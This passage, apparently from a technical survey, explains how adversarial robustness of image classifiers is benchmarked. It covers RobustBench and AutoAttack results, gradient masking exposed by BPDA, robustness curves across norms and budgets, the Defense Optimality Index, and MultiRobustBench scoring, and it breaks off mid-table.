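RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies this worst-case count to published defences. Each of its boards for deliberate attacks covers a single norm and budget. The one discussed here uses CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, so its ranking may not hold at other budgets. According to Croce and colleagues, the maintainers themselves run AutoAttack on each entry, trying each attack in the suite only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The board shows each entry's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best known attack, and ranks entries by the second.

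RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers that use randomness when they classify, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features mostly make gradient-based attacks fail without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably against them. The rule on randomness would have excluded the noise-based defence that Zhang and colleagues re-tested. The restrictions may also exclude good defences, but the maintainers accept this risk of bias because they prefer reliable figures to a leaderboard open to every defence. They promise to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear.

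A copy of the board from April 2026 has 99 entries. These are the ones that matter here:

| Rank | Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| 2 | the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 70.08 | 69.71 |
| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
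| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | 68.06 |
| 11 | WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| 16 | the 2021 network with a neural ODE block | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

### Three additions that lost their lead

Three of these entries add a component to a network that is also on the leaderboard. Each has higher robust accuracy than the original network under AutoAttack, but lower robust accuracy under the best known attack.

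Two of them use MeanSparse. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to an adversarially trained network before its activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. Each channel in the network carries a set of numbers. If a number lies within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation from its channel's average, the filter replaces it with the average. It leaves other numbers unchanged. The researchers reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. They claimed a record of 75.28% under AutoAttack, up from 73.71% without the filter.

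Within the filtered range, a small change in the input does not change the output, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks the gradient, but they report that it also helped against attacks that use no gradients, and that an attack adapted to the filter removed only a little of the gain.

RobustBench lists lower figures from backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged, but computes the gradients as if a smoother step replaced the filter. With this change, the two versions of APGD reduced the record entry to 73.10% and the other MeanSparse entry from 72.08% to 68.94%. The latter would rank third under AutoAttack alone, but it now ranks seventh, three places below the same network without the filter.

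There is no longer evidence that the filter makes a network more robust. This does not prove that it makes a network less robust, since the figures for the original networks are also upper estimates and could still fall. The third entry, with the neural ODE block, had a larger drop. It would rank fifth under AutoAttack alone but ranks sixteenth, because altered pictures made to fool the original network often fooled the extended one too.

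The two robust accuracies are identical for 83 of the 99 entries and differ by more than two points for only four. AutoAttack may be nearly as good as any other attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks, or nobody may have tried very hard to beat it on most of them. Both explanations are probably partly true. A lack of effort would make the ranking unfair to defences that have attracted specialised attacks.

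### MixedNUTS and the price of clean accuracy

Merging several attacks into one worst case gives each classifier a single robust accuracy within the board's threat model, but it doesn't determine whether to favor clean or robust accuracy. MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy than the unmodified RaWideResNet (95.19% versus 93.27%) but lower robust accuracy (69.71% versus 71.07%).

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary network that is accurate on clean pictures with a robust one. It treats the ordinary network's answer as certain and averages the two networks' probabilities, giving the robust network weight α. When the networks disagree, the combination outputs the robust network's label only if the robust network gives that label a probability more than (1−α)/α higher than it gives the ordinary network's label. At α = 0.6, the gap must exceed two thirds. If α were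 below one half, the gap would have to exceed 1, so the combination would always output the ordinary network's label.

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. If the robust network is unsure about a clean picture, the more accurate network determines the answer, while a confident robust network can override the other's wrong answer on an altered picture. Bai and colleagues widen this difference in confidence with a transformation that has three adjustable parameters and doesn't require retraining either network. The lower figure of 69.71% comes from a version of AutoAttack that they adapted to their own design.

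MixedNUTS leads by 1.92 points in clean accuracy and trails by 1.36 in robust accuracy, so it has the higher expected accuracy if attackers alter less than 1.92/(1.92 + 1.36), or about 59%, of inputs. Using the AutoAttack figure of 70.08% instead would raise this threshold to 66%, so even this small correction to the measured robustness moves the threshold by seven points.

But a buyer who can choose from the whole leaderboard has little reason to make that comparison, because the first-ranked network beats the RaWideResNet on both measures. MixedNUTS leads the first-ranked network by 1.51 points on clean accuracy and trails it by 4.00 on robust accuracy, which lowers the break-even share to about 0.27.

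Only three of the 99 entries are not dominated on these two measures. The third is adaptive smoothing, which also combines an ordinary and a robust network. Its clean accuracy is 0.04 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, or four pictures out of 10,000, and its robust accuracy is 1.65 points lower. It would be the best choice only if attackers altered less than about 2.4% of inputs. Even then, a lead of four pictures is too small to rely on. The ordinarily trained network at the bottom of the board, with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, is less accurate than MixedNUTS on both measures. These comparisons exclude running costs, which are higher for the combined systems because they run two large networks.

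### Signs that an attack has failed

A combined worst-case figure is only as reliable as the attacks behind it, so evaluators look for results that effective attacks should not produce. Carlini and colleagues list several, including a single-step attack that succeeds on more images than a multi-step one. A multi-step attack can do everything a single-step attack can, so it is probably faulty if it succeeds less often. In that case, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting its success and loss against the number of steps, and trying a smaller step size.

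The other checks follow similar reasoning. Allowing a larger change to the picture should never make an attack less successful. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed on every picture, if only by turning it into a picture of something else. If doubling the number of steps adds successes, the attack had stopped too early. An attack that uses gradients has more information about its target, so it should succeed more often than one that doesn't use them or one that reuses pictures made to fool another network. When it doesn't, the advice is to look at the individual pictures on which only the attack with less information succeeded.

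According to the guidelines, failing to run the basic checks can invalidate a claim of robustness. But Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. A useless defence may pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time, such as adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, did not meet every item.

When Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beats the gradient-based attacks, it points to a weakness in those attacks that may or may not have hidden a serious lack of robustness. Croce and Hein's results include both cases. On the interpolation network, Square Attack left 66.88% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 71.40% for APGD with cross-entropy, and the network's true robustness was far lower than either figure. On the extra-data network, APGD was the stronger of the two, as expected.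 On handwritten digits, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of nine networks, but one of those eight had a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and the merged attacks left 93.96%.

RobustBench automates one check, in which AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after Square Attack lowered one network's robust accuracy by more than ten points. AutoAttack measured that network's robust accuracy at 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.40%. The board also marks the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable. It does not mark either MeanSparse entry, so the warning did not detect a gradient problem that accounted for two or three points.

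### How far attacks fall short of the best solution found

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of the attacks themselves in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and ran the better ones on four ImageNet networks too. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward passes and gradient computations combined per picture.

For each picture, they took the smallest successful change found by any attack as the best known solution. They then compared areas under robustness curves, up to the budget ε₀ at which the best solutions have fooled the network on every picture:

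optimality = (c·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c·ε₀ − area for the best solutions)

Here c is clean accuracy. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best solution on every picture and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Suppose a network classifies four pictures correctly and the best changes have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then ε₀ is 8 and the area under the best curve is the average size, 5. An attack that needs changes of sizes 3, 4, 8 and 10 has an area of 5.75, because sizes above 8 count as 8. Its optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5), or 0.75.

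No attack averaged 100% across the networks. On CIFAR-10 the best scores were 97.6% in ℓ∞, 92.9% in ℓ2, 93.2% in ℓ1 and 98.4% in ℓ0. The best ℓ∞ attack was a targeted version of APGD, which is reassuring for AutoAttack. The one-step fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, and the worst implementation in ℓ∞ scored 32%. Cinà and colleagues take the best attacks' shortfall from 100% as a reason to combine attacks. The true shortfall may be larger, since the best known solutions come from the same pool of gradient-based attacks.

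The same attack can also score very differently in different software. APGD in ℓ1 scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version makes five random starts instead of one, so it used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets. The extra starts would not hurt and might help in a test at one fixed budget with no limit on passes, so the low score reflects the test conditions as well as the code. On ImageNet, APGD in ℓ2 scored 36.2% in the original code and 95.9% in another library, AdvLib, which used a different loss function by default.

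*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to check an implementation before using it to judge a model, particularly for safety or regulatory purposes.

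## Thirty image classifiers compared across budgets and norms

RobustBench ranks defences at one budget in one norm, so its order may not hold at other budgets or in other norms. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer raised this problem before the leaderboard existed. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), they called the budget and the norm "two somewhat arbitrary choices" and proposed plotting a classifier's error under attack against the budget, which gives the robustness curve turned upside down.

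They also showed that the choice of norm matters little for a linear classifier. Such a classifier labels a picture x by which side of a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, it falls on. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has size |w·x + b| divided by a norm of w. That divisor depends on how we measure the change but is the same for every picture, so switching norms only stretches or squeezes the accuracy curve along the budget axis. This doesn't hold for curved boundaries. Göpfert and her co-authors placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, but at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ2 accuracy curve drops from 100% to zero at a single budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in steps. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so we can't infer a network's ℓ1 robustness from its ℓ2 curve.

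### Early evidence that curves cross

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 classifiers, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They plotted accuracy against the budget and against the attack's strength, measured in steps or queries. One CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and another with TRADES, a later form of adversarial training. Under gradient attacks in ℓ∞, the TRADES classifier was more accurate than the PGD-trained one at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under a many-step attack, so a table for that budget alone would not show the reversal.

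Some comparisons also depended on the attack. ADP, a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, tied with the PGD-trained network at 56.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but scored only 12.2% under the many-step attack, compared with 48.3% for the PGD-trained network. RSE, which adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, scored 79.7% against an attack that sees only the network's output probabilities, compared with 66.7% for TRADES. A stronger attack with the same access reduced RSE to 48.6% and TRADES to 55.8%. Both discrepancies came from weak attacks, and taking the worst result across attacks for each image would remove them. The change in ranking between TRADES and PGD training may well be real, because it occurs between different budgets.

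Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the ranking of small CIFAR-10 networks changed more completely within the range of budgets researchers normally use. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracies, in percent. The "robust loss" method trains with a mathematical bound on the worst-case loss, and the two margin methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

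| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margin in several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training goes from first place to third to last. Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no general limit to such crossings. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier leads at every budget on the first list and the other leads at every budget on the second. The proof uses data built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often real curves cross. The same paper gives an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞, which is possible because changing the norm stretches each classifier's curve by a different amount.

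Despite this, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. Testing at a single budget can make studies appear to contradict each other. One group reported that Transformers, a newer type of network, resist attacks better than convolutional networks, while another found no advantage. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attributed the disagreement to the studies' different budgets, and plotted curves for 55 ImageNet models instead.

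### The thirty classifiers and the attacks on them

Scionis and colleagues drew robustness curves for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, labelled C1 to C20, and 10 ImageNet classifiers, labelled I1 to I10. They attacked each one on 1,000 images in each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Nearly all the classifiers were adversarially trained against a single norm, most often ℓ∞.

A fixed-budget attack tests only whether the network can be fooled within that budget, so drawing a curve with one requires repeating the attack at many budgets. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest change that fools the network. Their own version of APGD, for example, tightens its limit after each success and loosens it after each failure. One run estimates this smallest change, d(x), for every picture, which is enough to draw the whole curve.

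Their pool has seven such attacks, with optional random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Running everything would take too many queries, so they built a combination that needs fewer. At each step they added or extended whichever run most improved the average optimality score, which Cinà and colleagues had defined for single attacks, per extra query. They recorded the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. They tuned it on 17 of the classifiers and checked it on the other 13.

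The 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all of those 13 in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. At the one ℓ∞ budget where people normally use AutoAttack, it remained stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, so the ℓ0 results have less outside support.

### How much the order changes with the budget

Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the classifiers with AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how far rankings depend on the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places.

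Changes in rank exaggerate the instability of some of these classifiers. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a gain of five points could move the lowest above the other six. A buyer who picks the wrong one of these seven loses little.

The difference between C9 and C19 is too large to dismiss in this way. C9 was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, and C19 against ℓ∞ changes alone. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 leads by 70.3% to 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, after which C9 leads by enough to score slightly higher over the whole curve, by 60.4 to 59.5. On ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but I1 leads at larger budgets.

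### The Defense Optimality Index

The whole-curve score is the Defense Optimality Index. To define it, Scionis and colleagues first combine all the classifiers in the pool into an imaginary one. On each picture, this imaginary classifier is as hard to fool as the best real classifier on that picture, so its smallest fooling change is

d*(x) = max over classifiers g of d(x; g).

The curve for d* is the defence frontier. A classifier's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Both areas run from a budget of zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An index of 100% would mean that the classifier matches the frontier at every budget.

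The area under a robustness curve has a simple meaning. A single picture contributes 1 to the curve's height until the budget reaches d(x), and nothing after that. Its share of the area is therefore

∫ 1[d(x) > ε] dε = d(x).

Averaging over N pictures shows that the area under the curve is the mean of the smallest fooling changes:

area = (1/N) Σ d(x).

A picture that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has d(x) = 0 and adds nothing. The upper limit of the area doesn't cut anything off either, because no classifier in the pool has a picture with d(x) beyond the end of the frontier. The index is therefore

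index of f = Σ d(x; f) / Σ d*(x).

Within one norm, the index's denominator is the same for every classifier, so ranking classifiers by the index gives the same order as ranking them by the mean smallest change that fools them.

This makes the index similar to a much older measure from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which defined robustness as the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's label. For pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, the 2015 measure still includes the distance to the nearest label change, whereas the index counts them as zero.

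### What the average hides

Like any mean, the index can owe a lot to a few large values. Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, have these smallest fooling changes on four pictures:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 80% |
| Frontier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 100% |

Q's index is 20 points higher than P's. But at a budget of 1.5, P classifies three of the four pictures correctly and Q only one. Q's index comes mostly from picture 4, which it still classifies correctly at budgets where every other picture is misclassified. An attacker limited to small changes would cause far more errors in Q than in P.

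Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that needs no choice of budget. Nobody has to name one, but taking the plain area gives every budget in the range equal weight. That weighting is right for an attacker whose budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the end of the frontier, which a security team rarely has reason to assume. The end of the frontier depends on whichever image in the pool needs the largest perturbation to be misclassified, not on what an attacker can do.

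*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) also criticizes an earlier area measure for using the entire curve instead of the part relevant to the planned application. One remedy is to compute the area only up to the largest budget of interest, E. The area then equals the mean of d(x) with every value above E counted as E. With E = 3, P's values become 0, 2, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2. Q's become 1, 1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, so P is now ahead. This requires choosing a budget again, but at least the choice is explicit.

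Very large budgets may also deserve less weight because robustness to them isn't always possible. Risse and colleagues measured how far CIFAR-10 pictures lie from the nearest picture of another class, and the closest pair differ by 0.27 in ℓ∞. Accuracy and robustness must conflict for this pair at half that distance, because the picture midway between the two is within 0.135 of both, and any label a classifier gives it will be wrong for one of them. Risse and colleagues conclude that the conflict starts at about 0.27, which is too high. The budget of 0.15 at which Dong and colleagues found PGD training ahead of TRADES already exceeds 0.135, though this affects only the closest pairs.

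The published scores include two more cases in which the winner depends on the budget. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, C4 leads the CIFAR-10 classifiers with 67.9%, compared with 66.7% for C6. On the index, C6 is first with 87.7 and C4 has 83.8, so their curves must cross somewhere. On ImageNet, I3 has the highest robust accuracy at the usual budget of 4/255, but its 54.1% is practically equal to I9's 54.0%. On the index, I3 is fourth with 75.0, while I9 has 83.9, so anyone who also cares about other budgets has a good reason to prefer I9.

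### Choosing one classifier for four norms

Scionis and colleagues rank the classifiers separately in each norm and don't combine the rankings, but a buyer who can install only one classifier has to combine them. The table gives the index for five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers at 12,000 queries. This author calculated the last three columns from the published scores. The regrets take all twenty classifiers into account, not only these five.

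| Classifier | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 56.4 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 65.6 | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 57.7 | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 62.7 | 50.1 | 33.2 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 30.7 | 13.5 | 74.2 |

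Counting wins does not identify a best classifier, because C16, C8, C11 and C6 win one norm each. Discarding dominated classifiers removes twelve of the twenty, including C2, C5 and C13, which C11 beats in every norm. The remaining eight are the five in the table plus C4, C12 and C19.

C6, C8 and C11 are each the best choice under some reasonable rule. C8 has the highest mean, almost three points above C11, but it is weak against ℓ∞ attacks, where it trails C6 by 44.4 points. C11 has the highest minimum and the smallest maximum regret, although it ranks first only in ℓ2. C6 is the best choice for a buyer who expects only ℓ∞ attacks, but it is among the worst for ℓ1.

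C8's lead on the mean is easy to overturn. Leaving out ℓ0 puts C11 ahead, by 66.9 to 66.4. A buyer might well leave it out if attackers are unlikely to alter a few pixels drastically, or because most published comparisons don't cover it. Giving ℓ∞ more weight also changes the leader. With the other three norms weighted equally, C8 leads until ℓ∞ makes up about 41% of the total weight, C11 leads from there to about 45%, and C6 leads above that. A buyer who estimates the ℓ∞ share at near 43% therefore can't rely on the mean to choose among the three.

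C11 still has the highest minimum score without ℓ0, at 54.5, and no other classifier's minimum is above 50. At the usual single budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, C11's robust accuracies are 43.6%, 77.1% and 44.0%. Their mean is 54.9%, compared with 49.9% for C8, and the lowest of them is more than seven points above any other classifier's lowest. For a buyer who doesn't know which norm to expect, C11 seems the most defensible choice of the twenty.

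That is weak evidence about whether ℓ2 training is the best route to general robustness, because the classifiers also differ in architecture, training data and age. The same researchers trained C10 with the same architecture as C11, but against ℓ∞, and it scores 23.5, 24.2, 56.4 and 70.7. Comparing these two is fairer and favours ℓ2 training outside ℓ∞, but they are only one pair.

The selection rules all favor I4 among the ten ImageNet classifiers, so a buyer does not need to choose between the rules. I4 is first in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 and trails I9 by 4.4 points in ℓ∞. It has the most wins, the highest mean (80.3 against 77.3 for I9), the highest minimum (73.8 against 68.5) and the smallest maximum regret. I9 is the only other classifier that no rival dominates, and it would have a higher weighted mean than I4 only if ℓ∞ made up more than about 55% of the total weight.

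### Why scores in different norms have no common unit

The ℓ0 score is a percentage of the frontier's mean number of altered pixels, while the ℓ∞ score is a percentage of the frontier's mean change in colour value. Adding the two scores treats 50% in one norm as equally good as 50% in the other, and it isn't obvious that it is.

The frontiers also depend on which classifiers are in the pool. If someone added a classifier that was outstanding in ℓ0 but useless otherwise, and it raised the area under the ℓ0 frontier by 11%, every existing ℓ0 score would fall by about a tenth. C11's would drop from 50.1 to 45.1, below C9's lowest score of 45.6, so C9 would then have the best minimum even though neither had been retested. Rankings within a single norm can't change this way, because a new frontier divides every score by the same number.

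The pool already contains such specialists. C16 has the highest ℓ0 score, but at the usual budgets its robust accuracy is 0.3% in ℓ1, 7.4% in ℓ2 and 0% in ℓ∞. It helps set the ℓ0 frontier, which lowers the ℓ0 scores of C8, C9 and C11 relative to their scores in other norms. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the pool, and have released a fixed pool so that later defences are scored against the same frontier. This keeps scores comparable over time, but a different pool could have given a different winner across norms.

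Using robust accuracy at fixed budgets avoids the frontier, but the budgets then need a common unit. The distances between classes that Risse and colleagues measured could serve as one, but two reasonable ways of using them disagree about how well the budgets match. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance from a picture to one of another class is 0.27 in ℓ∞, 3.61 in ℓ2 and about 131 in ℓ1. The usual budgets are 12%, 14% and 9% of these distances, which makes them look fairly well matched. The picture farthest from any other class is 0.70 away in ℓ∞, 18.57 in ℓ2 and about 831 in ℓ1. The same budgets are 4.5%, 2.7% and 1.4% of those distances, which makes the ℓ∞ budget look three times as large as the ℓ1 budget.

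Matching budgets by how visible the changes are would be closer to what most people want from a threat model. Göpfert and colleagues point out that a person's ability to notice a change depends on the picture, so no norm can measure it exactly. A buyer can still show people pictures altered at several budgets and choose the budgets at which the changes seem equally noticeable. The resulting budgets would apply to one set of pictures and one group of viewers, which may be all the buyer needs.

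### Rejecting a candidate after a cheap test

Drawing full curves in several norms takes many queries, and much of that effort goes on classifiers that turn out to be worse than the one already in use. Scionis and colleagues give a procedure for stopping early:

1. Attack the established classifier with the full 12,000 queries per picture and keep its curve.
2. Attack the candidate with 4,000 queries, on the same pictures and in the same norm.
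3. If the candidate's curve is already below the established one at every budget, reject the candidate.
4. If the curves are close or cross, resume the same run, going to 8,000 and then 12,000 queries.

They used this procedure to reject C9 in favour of C6 under ℓ∞ changes. It doesn't justify accepting a candidate early, though, because a lead at 4,000 queries may disappear by 12,000.

The condition in step 3 is strict. Every curve starts at clean accuracy, so a candidate with higher clean accuracy than the established classifier cannot fail it, however poor its robustness. A buyer can relax the condition by comparing the curves only over a chosen range of budgets, or by comparing areas. If the candidate's area at 4,000 queries is below the established classifier's at 12,000, further queries cannot change that order. A candidate with a smaller area may still be better at the small budgets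 that matter to the buyer, as P was in the example with four pictures.

Comparisons must use the actual areas, not the index. More queries lower the frontier as well as the classifier's own curve, so a classifier's index can rise as the attack gets stronger. C9's ℓ0 index rose from 60.8 at 4,000 queries to 64.6 at 12,000, although its curve can only have fallen. A buyer who compared one classifier's index from a small number of queries with another's from the full number could reject the wrong classifier.

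A rejection also applies only to the norm tested. C9 loses to C6 at every budget in ℓ∞ but has the higher index in the other three norms, with a lead of 34.5 points in ℓ1. A buyer worried about several norms would have to run the same test in each of them before discarding C9.

For these thirty classifiers, the 4,000-query test usually gives results close to those of the full 12,000-query test. No robust accuracy at the usual budgets fell by more than 3.2 points between the two. A much weaker test can be badly misleading. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 ordinary pretrained networks with PGD at a small ℓ2 budget, first with 10 steps and then with 200. Of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another network's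 accuracy fell by just two points between the two attacks. Across all 42 networks, accuracy under the 10-step attack had almost no rank correlation with the later drop (−0.006).

These results also show why step 1 of the procedure needs the full attack. If ViT-B/16 were the established classifier and had faced only the short attack, a sound candidate scoring 50% would look worse and the buyer would reject it. The buyer has to test the established classifier with a stronger attack than the one used on the candidate.

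The short attack does contain a better warning sign than its accuracy figure. For each picture, Huang and colleagues recorded the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the score of its closest rival on the original picture. They compared how far one gradient step lowered the margin, D₁, with how far the ten-step attack lowered it, D₁₀. They called the difference "drift" after dividing it by L, the drop that the gradient at the original picture predicts:

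drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

Large drift means the attack kept finding weaknesses that were not apparent from the first gradient, so more steps may well find others. A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its loss of accuracy under the long attack.

Drift helps a buyer who can run the long attack on only some candidates. In the experiments, the long attack took about 41 GPU-hours for the whole set, and the short attack took about two. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points under the long attack. Testing only the 11 networks with the largest drift would find 11 of those 17, while testing the 11 with the highest accuracy under the short attack would find five. However, Huang and colleagues tested ordinary networks, and drift relies on gradients. A defence that makes gradients uninformative could have low drift and still fail against an attack that works around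 them.

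## MultiRobustBench: the best on average and the best in the worst case

The thirty classifiers in the previous comparison were tested only against changes measured by a norm. An attacker can also move parts of a picture slightly or shift its colours. In 2023 Dai and colleagues published MultiRobustBench to test defences against this wider range. They ran nine types of attack, at 20 strengths each, on 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. They ranked the networks on two leaderboards, one for average results and one for the worst case, and no network is in the top three of both.

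Three of the nine attack types limit the change to the picture by its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. StAdv moves each pixel a small distance, and the elastic attack does the same with a smoothed pattern of movements. ReColor shifts the colours of neighbouring pixels in similar ways. Two JPEG attacks alter the compressed version of the picture, one under an ℓ1 limit and one under an ℓ∞ limit. The last type limits the LPIPS distance, which compares the internal values that a trained network computes for two pictures. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than these norms do.

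Many of the attack strengths go well beyond the usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ attacks run from 0.005 to 0.1 in equal steps, so 14 of the 20 exceed the usual budget. In ℓ2, 16 of the 20 do. The average score gives every strength equal weight, so within these norms it mostly reflects performance against large changes.

### Attacks the developer did not expect

An unforeseen attack is one the developer did not use in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued that attackers change their methods, so a defence needs testing on attacks it was not built for. They created four new attacks for ImageNet networks and found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen ones.

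Dai and colleagues distinguish two sets of attacks. The first contains the attacks that can occur once the classifier is in use. The second, the knowledge set, contains the attacks that the developer can use to train and select a model. The developer has full knowledge if the sets are the same, partial knowledge if they overlap only partly, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. For example, a developer who prepares only for invisible changes to a picture has no knowledge of an attacker who covers part of it with a visible patch.

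The benchmark counts unaltered pictures as one more condition, for a total of 181, and reports the share that each network's training covered. A network trained against ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 covers five conditions (2.76%), which are four ℓ2 strengths and the unaltered pictures. No entry covers more than 21. The scores therefore mostly measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, but only as long as developers don't use the test set in development. A network trained on all nine attack types could rank first without being any safer against a tenth. A buyer who chooses from the leaderboard also adds all nine types to the knowledge set, because its definition includes model selection.

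### The competitiveness ratio

To keep the hardest attack from determining every worst-case score, Dai and colleagues divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any network could reach:

ratio(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here h is the network and P is one attack at one strength. The best possible accuracy, acc*(P), is unknown, so MultiRobustBench estimates it as the average accuracy of three small networks (ResNet-18s) trained on that attack. The average score is the mean of the ratios over all 181 conditions, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

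An invented example with three attacks shows how the two scores can disagree.

| | ℓ2 | Colour | Elastic | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 70 | 80 | 40 | | |
| M, accuracy | 63 | 60 | 2 | | |
| M, ratio | 90 | 75 | 5 | 56.7 | 5 |
| N, accuracy | 49 | 48 | 12 | | |
| N, ratio | 70 | 60 | 30 | 53.3 | 30 |

M has the better average and N the better worst case, but M's lead on the average depends on the reference networks. If the elastic references had reached only 20%, the elastic ratios would double to 10 for M and 60 for N, and N would lead on the average too, by 63.3 to 58.3. N takes the lead when the elastic reference falls below about 28.6%. Dividing by a low reference makes each point of accuracy under that attack count for more, so a badly trained reference gives its attack too much weight. If all the references are too low by the same factor, the ranking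 doesn't change, because every ratio rises by that factor.

Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 because it is quick to train. A larger network, or one trained on more data, can beat it, so ratios can exceed 100.

Unlike regret, a network's ratio does not change when another network is added to the table, because the references stay fixed. The two measures can also rank failures differently. If the reference is the best accuracy available, a network with 1% accuracy against a reference of 4% has a regret of only 3 points but a ratio of 25. A network with 60% against a reference of 80% has a regret of 20 points and a ratio of 75.

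### Two leaderboards with different leaders

These are the top three networks on each leaderboard in the 2023 paper.

| Leaderboard | Training | Clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with learned noise, extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2, extra synthetic data | 91.79 | 65.44 |
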